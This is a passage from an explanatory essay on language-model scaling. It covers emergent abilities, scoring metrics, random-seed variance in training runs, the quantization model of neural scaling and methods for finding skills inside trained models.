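The Brier score doesn't help much either, because it also depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong option. In the 2024 results, it tracked compute about as poorly as the rescaled probability did. This is an important qualification to the 2023 paper, which had presented the Brier score as a way to reveal smooth and predictable improvement, because a score can change gradually and still be hard to forecast. All three of the 2023 authors also worked on the 2024 paper. The 2024 team suggested fitting a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, but left open whether such trends would hold for larger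 models.

### Whether anyone could have seen the jumps coming

Some critics attributed the jumps to the graphs rather than the scoring. Researchers usually plot model size on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the size by the same amount, and the critics suggested that the curves would look smooth on an ordinary axis. Wei replotted one task on an ordinary axis and still saw a sharp rise between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. He also pointed out that developers increase model size by multiples, as with PaLM's roughly eightfold steps.

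If parameter count were plotted on a linear axis, GPT-3's seven smaller models would crowd into the left-hand 8% of the graph, and the jump in addition scores would become a long, much gentler slope across the rest. But the scores would be the same, and a researcher with only the smallest models would be no better able to predict the next one's score.

Testing models closer together in size wouldn't necessarily help either. Wei agreed that one extra parameter is unlikely to take a model from 50% accuracy to 90%, but he was concerned about the flat scores below the rise. For GPT-3's arithmetic, the larger tests showed that accuracy in the flat part was above zero. If accuracy is 0.01% in one model and 0.1% in the next, a researcher with enough test questions can detect a trend.

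A more serious objection is that a smoother metric found after the jump is not a forecast. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores in larger models. In a LessWrong discussion, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, one commenter argued that researchers had chosen accuracy without thinking about scaling, whereas the smoother metrics came later, to explain away known results. Another replied that partial credit is an ordinary idea, and predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would continue to show gradual progress on most tests. The first commenter then asked what these metrics had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since the paper.

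The defense of partial credit is reasonable, but it doesn't answer that question. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, argued a related point: the abilities were still unpredictable because the 2023 paper did not explain how to predict which metrics would jump, or when. Barak adds that nobody knows how to divide many real tasks, particularly those that involve reasoning, into simpler steps until someone has solved them, and without known steps there is no p to measure.

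Schaeffer made a much stronger claim in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford HAI, his university's AI institute. He said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." His paper doesn't support this. It predicted what rescoring existing models would show, not what a larger model would be able to do. It also says plainly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

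To predict GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, a forecaster who knew the scoring rule would still have needed to know how fast the loss on answer tokens falls with size. If accuracy is p^L, its negative logarithm equals L times the loss per token. Accuracy rose from 8% to 80% between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the loss per answer token must have fallen by a factor of about 11. Loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly. At the exponent of 0.076 from the 2020 scaling laws, the same increase in size would cut the loss by only about 18%, and accuracy would have risen from 8% to about 13%.

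The scoring rule alone therefore cannot turn the slow decline in average loss into this jump. The independence assumption makes these figures rough, but the gap between 13% and 80% is large. GPT-3's loss on sums must have fallen much faster than its loss on general text. That fall may well have been smooth, but it could have served as a warning only if someone had measured the smaller models' loss on sums, with enough questions to see a trend, before OpenAI trained the largest one.

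## How chance in training decides whether a model of a given size gains an ability

Each point on GPT-3's addition curve comes from a single training run. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% of the sums right, but with a different random seed it might have got 2% or 60%, and the published scores can't rule that out. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied this problem in models small enough to train hundreds of times. They report that models of the same size often fall into two groups, one that has gained an ability and one that hasn't. The odds of gaining the ability, however, usually improve gradually with size.

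### Two hundred runs at each size

In the main experiment, the team trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Only a model that has learned a general method for adding should cope with the extra digits. To make a general method easier to learn, the team labeled each digit's position and had the models write their answers backwards. Starting with the units lets a model work out each carry before it needs it.

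Some models had six layers with 1 to 12 attention heads per layer. Others had 1 to 12 layers with eight heads per layer. At each size, the team trained 200 models that differed only in their seed. They tested each model on 64,000 sums and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

At many sizes the distribution of accuracies was bimodal, with a low cluster and a high cluster. As the models grew, more runs landed in the high cluster. The most common accuracy stayed low until the high cluster became the larger one, then jumped. The average rose much more gradually, because each increase in size changed the outcome for only some runs. Zhao and colleagues also counted the runs with an accuracy above 20%. The share of these successful runs rose gradually, and so did their average accuracy, except for a sharp change between two and three layers.

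The same runs can produce both a jump and a gradual rise. Suppose, for example, that successful runs get 90% of sums right, failed runs get none right, and the chance that a run succeeds at four successive model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average accuracy | Most common accuracy | Chance that the first success comes at this size, with one run per size |
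|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 9% | 0% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 27% | 0% | 27% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% | 38% |
| Largest | 90% | 81% | 90% | 23% |

The first success comes at the third size if the two smaller models fail and the third succeeds, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%. In the remaining 2.5% of cases, all four models fail. A team that trains one model per size will probably see a jump, but the size at which it appears depends partly on chance. Two teams using the same recipe would see the first success at the same size only about 28% of the time. About a quarter of teams would also see a larger model fail after a smaller one had succeeded, which could easily be mistaken for inverse scaling. Chance could explain some of the differences between the thresholds of GPT-3, LaMDA and other model families.

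Zhao and colleagues drew curves like these from their own runs by joining models that shared a seed number. Some curves jumped sharply, and others were nearly straight. Sharing a seed number doesn't link models of different sizes, because a larger model has more weights to set, so each curve is in effect a random choice of one run per size. The printed curves are the most extreme of hundreds, so they show how much chance can affect the shape, and a typical curve would be less striking.

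### A continuous error score

Exact-match scoring on 40-digit sums is just the kind of rule that can turn steady improvement into a jump, so the two clusters might have come from the scoring. To check, the team used a score with no cutoff. For each sum, they calculated the loss on every token of the correct answer, assuming that the earlier tokens were right, and kept only the largest loss. They then averaged these worst losses over all the sums:

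error = average over sums of (largest token loss in the answer)

This score changes only slightly when a model's token losses change slightly. The runs still formed two clusters on this score, and also on the lowest probability that a model gave to any correct token. The cutoff in the accuracy score therefore cannot fully explain the split.

However, scoring each answer by its worst token makes a visible split more likely. The team used the largest loss because errors were rare and an average would have hidden them. A model that is confident and right about 39 digits but badly wrong about one therefore gets a poor score. Averaging might have brought the clusters closer together. On a second task, counting, the failed runs were already much more spread out under the continuous score than under accuracy.

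### Minimum capacity and the apparent threshold

Every run of the smallest addition models failed. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two heads per layer, and their scores formed a separate, high cluster from the start. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high. The three-layer figure is slightly uncertain, because an appendix lists two-layer models among those whose addition scores split most clearly into high and low clusters.

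In the counting task, a model is given two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write out the sequence from one to the other. The team trained 250 models of each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. Models with a single layer were nearly perfect at the lengths used in training, but none could complete the longer sequences, however wide the model was. Minimum capacity therefore depends on a model's shape as well as its size.

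Counting accuracy also followed a U-shaped curve: as the team widened four-layer models, the average fell before it recovered. But among the runs that scored above 50%, average accuracy kept rising, so the dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded. This differs from the inverse scaling on McKenzie and colleagues' distractor tasks, where larger models consistently learn the wrong thing. A fall in the share of successful runs may not explain the results in their contest, since the counting models were small and learned only to count.

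### Why larger networks might have better odds

One possible reason comes from an even simpler problem. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, trained small networks on a puzzle about a light bulb and a row of switches. Only a few of the switches matter, and flipping any one of those turns the bulb on or off. Each training example gives the switch settings and the bulb's state, and the network has to predict the state for new settings. Finding only some of the relevant switches doesn't help, so a network that has found all but one still does no better than guessing. If 3 switches out of 50 matter, there are 19,600 possible sets.

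Training begins with random weights, and a few neurons happen to start out well placed to find the right switches from relatively little data. A wider network has more neurons, so it is more likely to include one of these. As a simplified calculation, suppose each neuron independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lucky start. The chance that a network with r neurons has at least one is then:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.999^r

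The chance that a network has at least one lucky neuron is about 10% for 100 neurons, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. This chance rises smoothly with width, although any particular network either has a lucky neuron or doesn't.

In experiments with 50 runs per setting, Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks succeeded more often. More training examples could also make up for a narrow network, so the chance of success depended on data as well as size. Their networks had two layers and no attention heads, so the mechanism is only a plausible explanation for the addition results. Nobody has confirmed it in a language model.

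### Forecasting the odds

If the chance of gaining an ability changes gradually with size, researchers could use size to forecast that chance even when they cannot forecast the outcome of a single run. In the example with four sizes, someone who knew the first three success rates could reasonably expect the fourth to be higher than 60%, but still wouldn't know whether the one large model they could afford to train would gain the ability.

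Zhao and colleagues described trends across the sizes they trained, but did not try to predict the success rate at a size they had left out. Such a forecast would need many training runs. If the true success rate at a small size is 10%, a researcher has to train 29 models of that size for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Below the minimum capacity, the success rate is zero, so training any number of models that small would not show that larger ones could gain the ability.

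### Multiple-choice questions and grammar

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead started from two of Alibaba's finished Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomly reset the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. Then they trained the whole network further on mixes of news articles and MMLU practice questions, using 80 different resets for each mix.

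When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to 0%. At 10%, the runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all runs scored around 25% or better when MMLU questions made up 10% of the data. Its runs split at lower shares, although the team used only 20 resets for those mixes.

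The clusters remained when the team measured loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy. For the smaller model at 10%, the team applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. If the true distribution had only one peak, a distance this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The ordinary training loss across the 80 runs did have a single, smooth peak, so a developer watching only that loss would not have seen that the runs had split.

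A model that scores near zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, is failing to give valid answers. The split therefore mostly separates runs that relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions from runs that didn't. Some runs in the upper cluster also recovered part of the original model's knowledge, but neither the split nor this recovery is evidence of a sudden gain in ability at law or chemistry.

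The team also went through the training data five times with the larger model and only twice with the smaller one, so the extra training may explain part of the larger model's reliability. All the runs of each model began with the same pretrained weights, except in the layers that the team reset, and then trained on a narrow mix of news and exam questions. The experiment is good evidence that chance can decide whether a damaged language model recovers an ability, but it doesn't show how often chance decides whether a new model gains one.

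A third experiment avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial English sentences. The models had to turn statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so the question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" begins with "Does." A model that instead moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence will begin with "Doesn't." The questions in the training data fitted both rules, so a model could learn either, though other sentences in the data made one rule more likely than the other.

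When 90% of those other sentences favored the correct rule, three-layer models formed a single cluster at around 70% accuracy and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. Greater size did not make the result more reliable here, because the rule a six-layer model learned depended on its seed.

### How much the seed matters in ordinary pretraining

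In ordinary pretraining, random seeds seem to make much less difference to most test scores. The best public evidence is PolyPythias, a set of fifty smaller Pythia runs with ten seeds per size. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size usually ended up with similar accuracy. On four tests where every model beat chance, they found only two outliers, both 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had suddenly spiked.

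In these two runs, statistics calculated from the weights began to differ from those of the other runs long before test scores fell. But the team could not reliably predict a run's final performance from these statistics until it had completed at least 120,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when stopping it would save little computation.

The search for outliers, which was not designed to find bimodal abilities, flagged only runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. If five runs out of ten succeed and five fail, each is only about one standard deviation from the average, so the search flags none. The team's graphs would still have shown such an even split as a wide spread. The choice of tests is a bigger limitation, because all the models could do the easy ones to some extent and none could do the hardest.

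Models trained with different seeds can also get nearly the same average score but answer many questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The kappa between seeds was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 63%.

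The same models can differ on a narrower test. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that some of the smallest Pythia models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten seeds learned to do so at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at different points in training.

The effect of the seed on a model's predictions also depends on size. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained Pythia models of each size with five different seeds and compared the probabilities they gave to the same tokens. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then grew apart between about steps 256 and 2,000, when they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again,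 while the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had begun. For rare words, the models ended up further apart than before training. If some abilities depend on rare material in the training text, the seed may matter most for those.

### Whether luck matters in the largest models

A few teams have repeated training runs for models with billions of parameters. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores ranged from about 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points across 13 tests, and the largest figure came from a test with only 100 questions. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds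 of a model with 3 billion parameters.

These small differences suggest that average scores vary little between seeds, but they are weaker evidence about sudden gains in ability. The ten models trained by Madaan and colleagues still scored at chance on MMLU when training stopped at 210 billion tokens. The team also trained a single 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its MMLU performance jumped at around 800 billion tokens, whether measured by accuracy or by a continuous score. The ten smaller runs may therefore have ended well before seeds could have made a difference. Three runs are also too few to rule out that some runs gain an ability while others don't. If one run in ten fails to gain an ability, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time.

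For any one ability, chance should matter less as models grow, because the probability of gaining it approaches 100%. But a larger model may also become able to learn harder abilities, and its odds of gaining those could still be 30% or 60%. The random seed therefore probably still matters for abilities a new model is only just able to learn. Direct evidence is scarce because developers rarely train a large model twice. Even for the original Pythia models, Biderman and colleagues estimated that the computing for 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million.

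A method that needs less compute is to measure how much a score varies between the last few checkpoints of a single run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with the training text in a different order. The tests whose scores varied most between checkpoints were mostly the ones whose scores varied most between runs. Variation between checkpoints is therefore useful for gauging ordinary noise, but it would be unreliable for a bimodal ability, because a run that has failed to learn addition may score close to zero at all of its last thirty checkpoints even if half of all runs with the same recipe would have learned it.

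In a plain-language summary of their work, Zhao and colleagues advise against judging what models of a given size can do from a single model. That advice applies more to failures than to successes. If the odds of gaining an ability are 60%, about four runs in ten will fail, so one failure doesn't show that the size is too small. One clear success does prove that a model of that size can gain the ability with that training recipe.

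## A theory of separate skills learned in order of frequency

Scoring rules and random seeds help explain why a test score jumps, but neither explains why loss falls along a power law. Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark of MIT proposed one explanation for both patterns in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suggested that a language model learns a huge number of separate skills, each suddenly, and that the loss curve looks smooth because each skill affects only a small share of the text.

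### All-or-nothing skills and a power law

The theory calls each skill or piece of knowledge a quantum (plural quanta), after Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum might be a single fact, or a procedure such as addition. A model needs such a procedure to continue the text "2534 + 7261 =", because there are too many possible sums to memorize. The theory makes three assumptions:

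1. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
3. The share of predictions that use a quantum falls as a power law with its rank, k, where the most widely used quantum has rank 1.

The third assumption gives the share for the kth quantum:

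p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over every rank, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1.

To get from these shares to a loss curve, suppose that every prediction uses exactly one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of a on the predictions that use them and b on all the others. Its average loss is then:

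L(n) = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all the ranks above n is close to n^(−α)/α, so the average becomes:

L(n) ≈ L∞ + B·n^(−α)

L∞ equals a, and B is the constant (b − a)/(α·ζ(α+1)). This is a power law in the number of quanta learned.

The jumps disappear from the average because each one is tiny. At α = 0.083, the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia, the most widely used quantum would be needed for about 8% of predictions. The thousandth would be needed for about one in 22,000, and learning it would remove less than 0.01% of the remaining reducible loss. Even a model with a million quanta would lack the one it needed for about 30% of its predictions.

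The derivation doesn't require every quantum to reduce loss by the same amount. If a model has higher loss on predictions that need rarer quanta, for example, the formula gains a logarithmic term, but the curve is still close to a power law once n is large.

### From quanta to parameters and data

Developers can't choose how many quanta a model learns, but they can choose its parameter count. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, c, a model with N parameters has room for N/c of them. Replacing n with N/c gives:

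L(N) − L∞ ∝ N^(−α)

For data, the theory assumes that a model must see some fixed number of examples, τ, before it learns a quantum. A training set of D tokens contains about D·p_k examples that use the kth quantum, so the last one learned is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and:

L(D) − L∞ ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

The exponent for data is smaller than the exponent for parameters because later quanta are rarer. Doubling the number of quanta learned takes twice the parameters but, at α = 0.083, about 2.1 times the text. The exponent for training steps is also α/(α+1) if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often the text uses it.

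Published exponents do not settle whether this is right. The Chinchilla results of Hoffmann and colleagues originally gave exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, where the theory would predict 0.25 for data. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, cite a later refit that gave 0.34 for parameters and 0.37 for data, and under the theory the data exponent can't be the larger one. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict the theory.

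### Five hundred parity puzzles

The team first tested the theory on an artificial task, multitask sparse parity, in which they knew every skill and controlled how often it appeared. The task consists of 500 versions of the light-switch puzzle that Edelman and colleagues used. Each input is a string of 600 bits, each 0 or 1. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is 1, and its position identifies the puzzle. The other 100 bits are random. Each puzzle depends on its own fixed set of three of these 100 bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise.

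The team made the puzzles' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common puzzle supplied about 35% of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. In a separate experiment, they kept the network large and varied the training set from 10,000 examples to 5 million.

The loss on each puzzle stayed on a plateau and then dropped sharply. Networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, and they solved more puzzles when they were larger or had more training data. The average loss over all 500 puzzles fell approximately as a power law. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) describe the same pattern in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, with each puzzle having its own abrupt transition as parameters, data or training steps increase.

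The exponents fit the theory less well than the general pattern did. The loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45, not the predicted 0.29. Halving a puzzle's frequency made it take about 1.75 times as long to learn, not twice as long as expected. The parameter exponent was lower than predicted when α was small and higher when α was large. Results across network sizes were noisier than results across training sets, and the team suspected that the random starting weights partly determined which puzzles a network learned.

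Liu and colleagues, including Michaud and Tegmark, attribute the extra speed to the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes in the weights. They trained a network on two puzzles, one ten times as common as the other, and the rare one took only about twice as long to learn. Errors on the common puzzle dominate the adjustments until the network has learned it. Those errors then nearly vanish, and Adam, the optimizer they used, scales up the much weaker signal from the rare puzzle.

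In the extreme case, the model learns skills one after another, and each takes the same time however rare it is. The exponent for training steps then rises from α/(α+1) to α. When the group repeated the 500-puzzle experiment with the best-performing versions of Adam, the exponents tended to lie between these two values.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging smooths the curve by training a network on 64 parity puzzles. The drop in average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on a typical puzzle. They also tested the two exponents at three values of α. The measured parameter exponents were within 6% of the predictions, but the data exponents were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve the researchers fitted.

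These experiments show that sudden learning of separate skills can produce a smooth power law. They are weaker evidence about language, because the researchers chose tasks with separate skills and set the frequencies themselves.

### Predictions that use one quantum or many

In the parity task, every answer depends on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, after traits like cystic fibrosis that depend on one gene. A polygenic prediction benefits from several quanta, just as many genes affect a person's height.

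Polygenic predictions improve gradually because models learn the relevant quanta at different sizes. Suppose four quanta help predict a certain word, and each lowers the loss on that word by 0.5. If models gain them at 100 million, 400 million, 2 billion and 10 billion parameters, the loss falls from 3 to 1 in four steps. With forty quanta and smaller steps, the decline would look smooth.

Minniti and colleagues produced the simplest version of this staircase. They built 32 tasks, each combining its own parity puzzle with one shared by all the tasks. On one of these tasks, the loss fell to a plateau when the network learned the task's own puzzle, then fell again when it learned the shared one.

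If the theory is right, most predictions in ordinary text must be polygenic, because loss on most tokens improved at several sizes in the Pythia models. The distribution of losses also suggests this. The Pythia losses did not form the two groups expected if every token were monogenic, one for predictions whose quantum the model had learned and one for the rest. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but tokens to which the models gave a probability of roughly 1 in 30 to 1 in 1,000 accounted for most of the average loss. The derivation of the power law assumes that every prediction is monogenic, so it can be only an approximation for language.

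The same distinction could explain why some BIG-bench tasks have high linearity and others high breakthroughness. A task should improve gradually if its quanta have widely spread ranks, and jump if it needs only one quantum, or several with similar ranks. Under all-or-nothing scoring, even a task with widely spread quanta can show a jump when the model learns the last of them.

### Forecasting a skill from its frequency

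The theory offers a way to predict when a model will learn a skill that smaller models lack completely, which a curve fitted to test scores does not. If one quantum is used half as often as another, its rank is 2^(1/(α+1)) times as large. At α = 0.083 that is about 1.9, so a model needs about 1.9 times the parameters to learn it. The model also needs twice the training text to see the same number of examples.

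| How often the text uses the new skill, compared with a known one | Parameters needed | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| A tenth as often | 8.4 times | 10 times |
| A hundredth as often | 70 times | 100 times |

For example, if models need at least 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens to learn a skill used once in a million tokens, they should need about 8.4 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens to learn one used once in 10 million tokens. The forecast is not very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.15, close to the value that Barkeshli and colleagues found for Pythia, the predicted parameter count would be 7.4 billion.

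A skill's frequency is hard to estimate. Michaud and colleagues say that such forecasts would be possible if someone could estimate how often a skill would improve predictions in the training text, but they don't make any forecasts for a language model. Counting printed sums would give the wrong figure for addition. Adding also helps to predict the totals on receipts and the final scores in match reports, and a model can complete many printed sums without adding, because the answer appears earlier in the document or is common enough to memorize. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast of model size is wrong by a factor of about eight, roughly the ratio in size between one PaLM model and the next.

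Researchers can look for quanta inside a trained model, but this doesn't help with skills the model hasn't learned yet. The 2023 method groups only tokens that the model already predicts confidently and correctly. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the groups often don't correspond to skills that people can interpret.

A forecaster also has to know which quanta a task requires. Suppose a type of word problem needs three quanta, used once in 100,000 tokens, once in a million and once in 10 million. A model can solve the problem only after learning the rarest. A forecaster who overlooked the rarest quantum would predict that a model about eight times too small could solve the problem.

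Even with the right frequencies, skills may differ in how many parameters they take up and how hard they are to learn. Minniti and colleagues therefore rank each skill by its frequency divided by its difficulty, so a rare but easy skill can come before a common but hard one. The parameters and training a skill needs may also depend on the model's architecture, so a forecast based on one architecture might fail for another. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the quantization model to argue that an architecture capable of more kinds of computation can learn more tasks with the same numbers of parameters and training tokens.

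### Whether learning is really discrete

Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Language models usually improve gradually, and the team accepted that describing learning as a smooth process might be simpler than assuming that most predictions depend on many hidden jumps. This is a serious weakness, because adding more quanta can explain almost any gradual curve.

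The few tokens on which loss drops abruptly should be easier to test. The team suggested training several models of each size with different seeds to see whether the average loss on such a token still drops abruptly. An abrupt drop in the average would be good evidence of a real threshold, but a smooth decline would not rule out discrete learning. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy rose fairly gradually even though individual runs mostly either succeeded or failed. It would be better to check whether the losses on that token form two groups across many models of the same size.

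Those addition results also complicate the idea that models learn quanta in a fixed order. If one run learns a skill and another run of the same size doesn't, frequency and parameter count can at best predict the probability that a model will learn it.

### How parameters and data limit each other

A different objection is that larger models learn more from the same text, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledged, so adding parameters can partly make up for a shortage of data. The original theory treats parameters and data as separate limits, and the number of quanta a model learns depends only on the tighter one. Under that theory, adding parameters would not help a model that was short of text.

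Michaud returned to the theory in a 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, built on its results to test a formula that combines the two limits:

L(N, U) = L∞ + (P/N + Q/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

U is the number of unique tokens in the training text, which the models in this study went through several times. P and Q are constants. The part in brackets shrinks as the model learns more quanta. If text is unlimited, only the parameter term remains and the exponent is α. If parameters are unlimited, the exponent is α/(1+α). Between these extremes, adding text or parameters lowers the loss.

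The team trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 million to 400 million different tokens. They compared the quanta formula with the one from Hoffmann and colleagues, which adds separate terms for parameters and data. Extra text lowered the loss more for larger models, whereas under the older formula it should lower the loss by the same amount at every model size. The typical error was 0.027 for the older formula and 0.013 for the quanta formula.

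The quanta formula also made better forecasts. When the team fitted both formulas without the 400-million-token runs and then predicted those runs, the quanta formula had a typical error of 0.015, compared with 0.031 for the other formula. Adding one more adjustable number, which controls how sharply one limit takes over from the other, reduced the error to 0.006.

This is good evidence that the loss depends on parameters and data together in roughly the way the theory suggests, at least for small models trained repeatedly on limited text. But it is not evidence that skills are discrete, because the formula depends on how much a model has learned in total and would work equally well if that total grew smoothly.

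The original theory also treats quanta as independent, although a model may need some skills before it can learn others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) call this assumption one of the theory's main limitations and study a parity task in which some puzzles combine others.

### A smooth explanation of the power law

The main rival explanation does not assume separate skills. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) treat learning as approximation, like drawing a curve with short straight lines. More parameters allow more lines, which fit the curve more closely everywhere.

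They assume that the features relevant to a prediction can vary in d independent ways, a number called the intrinsic dimension. The network in effect divides the space of possible inputs into small cubes with sides of length s and fits a simple linear function inside each one. The exponent follows in three steps:

1. Filling the space takes about s^(−d) cubes. If the number of cubes is proportional to N, then s is proportional to N^(−1/d).
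2. The gap between a smooth curve and a straight-line approximation grows as s².
3. The reducible loss grows as the square of that gap, or s⁴, which makes it proportional to N^(−4/d).

The parameter exponent is therefore about 4/d. Halving the sides of the cubes takes 2^d times as many parameters, so progress is slow when d is large.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training small networks to imitate other networks whose outputs depended on 2 to 19 inputs. They measured the intrinsic dimension separately, from the distances between the networks' internal states, and it closely matched the value the exponent implied. It also matched for a simple image classifier.

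The match was much worse for language. An exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters was at least 90. This result doesn't contradict the theory, which gives only a minimum exponent because the loss can fall faster if the data has a simple structure. Dimension measurements also become less reliable above about 20. Still, the theory doesn't explain the value of the exponent for language.

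One of their experiments suggests that a network can learn separate parts of a task without learning any of them suddenly. The networks had to imitate the sum of two or three unrelated functions, each with its own inputs. The loss followed a power law, and its exponent matched the most complex function rather than the combined dimension, which is the result expected if the network handled each function separately. Two or three parts allow too few jumps to average into a smooth curve, so the network must have improved gradually on the parts themselves.

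Both theories produce a power law, so a smooth loss curve can't show which is right. They differ most on individual predictions. Smooth approximation fits the gradual improvement on most tokens without any hidden quanta, but it doesn't explain the abrupt drops on others, if those drops are more than noise. It also doesn't predict when a model will learn to add, because its exponent describes only the average loss.

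## Evidence for separate skills inside trained models

If a language model is a collection of separate skills, its predictions should fall into groups that rely on different parts of the network. Researchers can look for such groups in finished models and in checkpoints saved during training, without waiting for a test score to jump. They have found hundreds of groups of similar predictions. Showing that each group relies on its own part of the network is much harder, and the best evidence so far comes from small models doing simple tasks such as copying.

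### Grouping predictions by their gradients

The theory of quanta came with a method for finding them. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* calls it Quanta Discovery from Gradients, or QDG. The gradient for a token is a list with one number per weight, giving how quickly the loss on that token would change if that weight changed. If a model uses the same component to predict two tokens, the weights in that component should matter to both, and the two gradients should look alike. QDG works in four steps:

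1. Compute the gradient for every token in a sample.
2. Rescale each gradient to the same length, so that only its direction counts.
3. Measure the angle θ between each pair of gradients and convert it to a similarity, 1 − θ/π. Identical directions score 1 and directions at right angles score 0.5.
4. Sort the tokens into a chosen number of clusters, so that similar gradients end up together.

Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on 10,000 tokens from the Pile, using the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They kept only tokens that the model predicted with a probability above about 90%, because a model that fails on a token may have no skill for predicting it. They also removed tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text. These tokens were very common, and QDG had trouble grouping them.

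The team set the number of clusters at 400. In one cluster, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers, as in a numbered list. The correct tokens were different numbers, but they all followed the same rule. In most clusters, however, the correct token was always the same. The team thought there was usually a coherent reason for the grouping, but a shared answer is weaker evidence of a shared skill than a shared rule is. The team also applied QDG to a model trained on simple children's stories. In one cluster, the model had to predict "time" after "Once upon a", and in another, it had to predict nouns that the story had already mentioned.

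The theory also predicts cluster sizes. If the use of quanta follows a power law with α = 0.083, cluster size should fall with rank at an exponent of about 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty that the team put at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is consistent with the prediction but also with many other values. On the parity puzzles, where the team had set the exponent to 1.4, QDG gave about 1.1.

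The prediction covers all the text a model reads, but the sample doesn't represent that text. Its 10,000 tokens were ones that a small model predicted well, and most tokens that could be predicted by copying earlier text were excluded. The clustering step would also return 400 clusters from any sample, whether or not the model has 400 skills.

### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth loss curve

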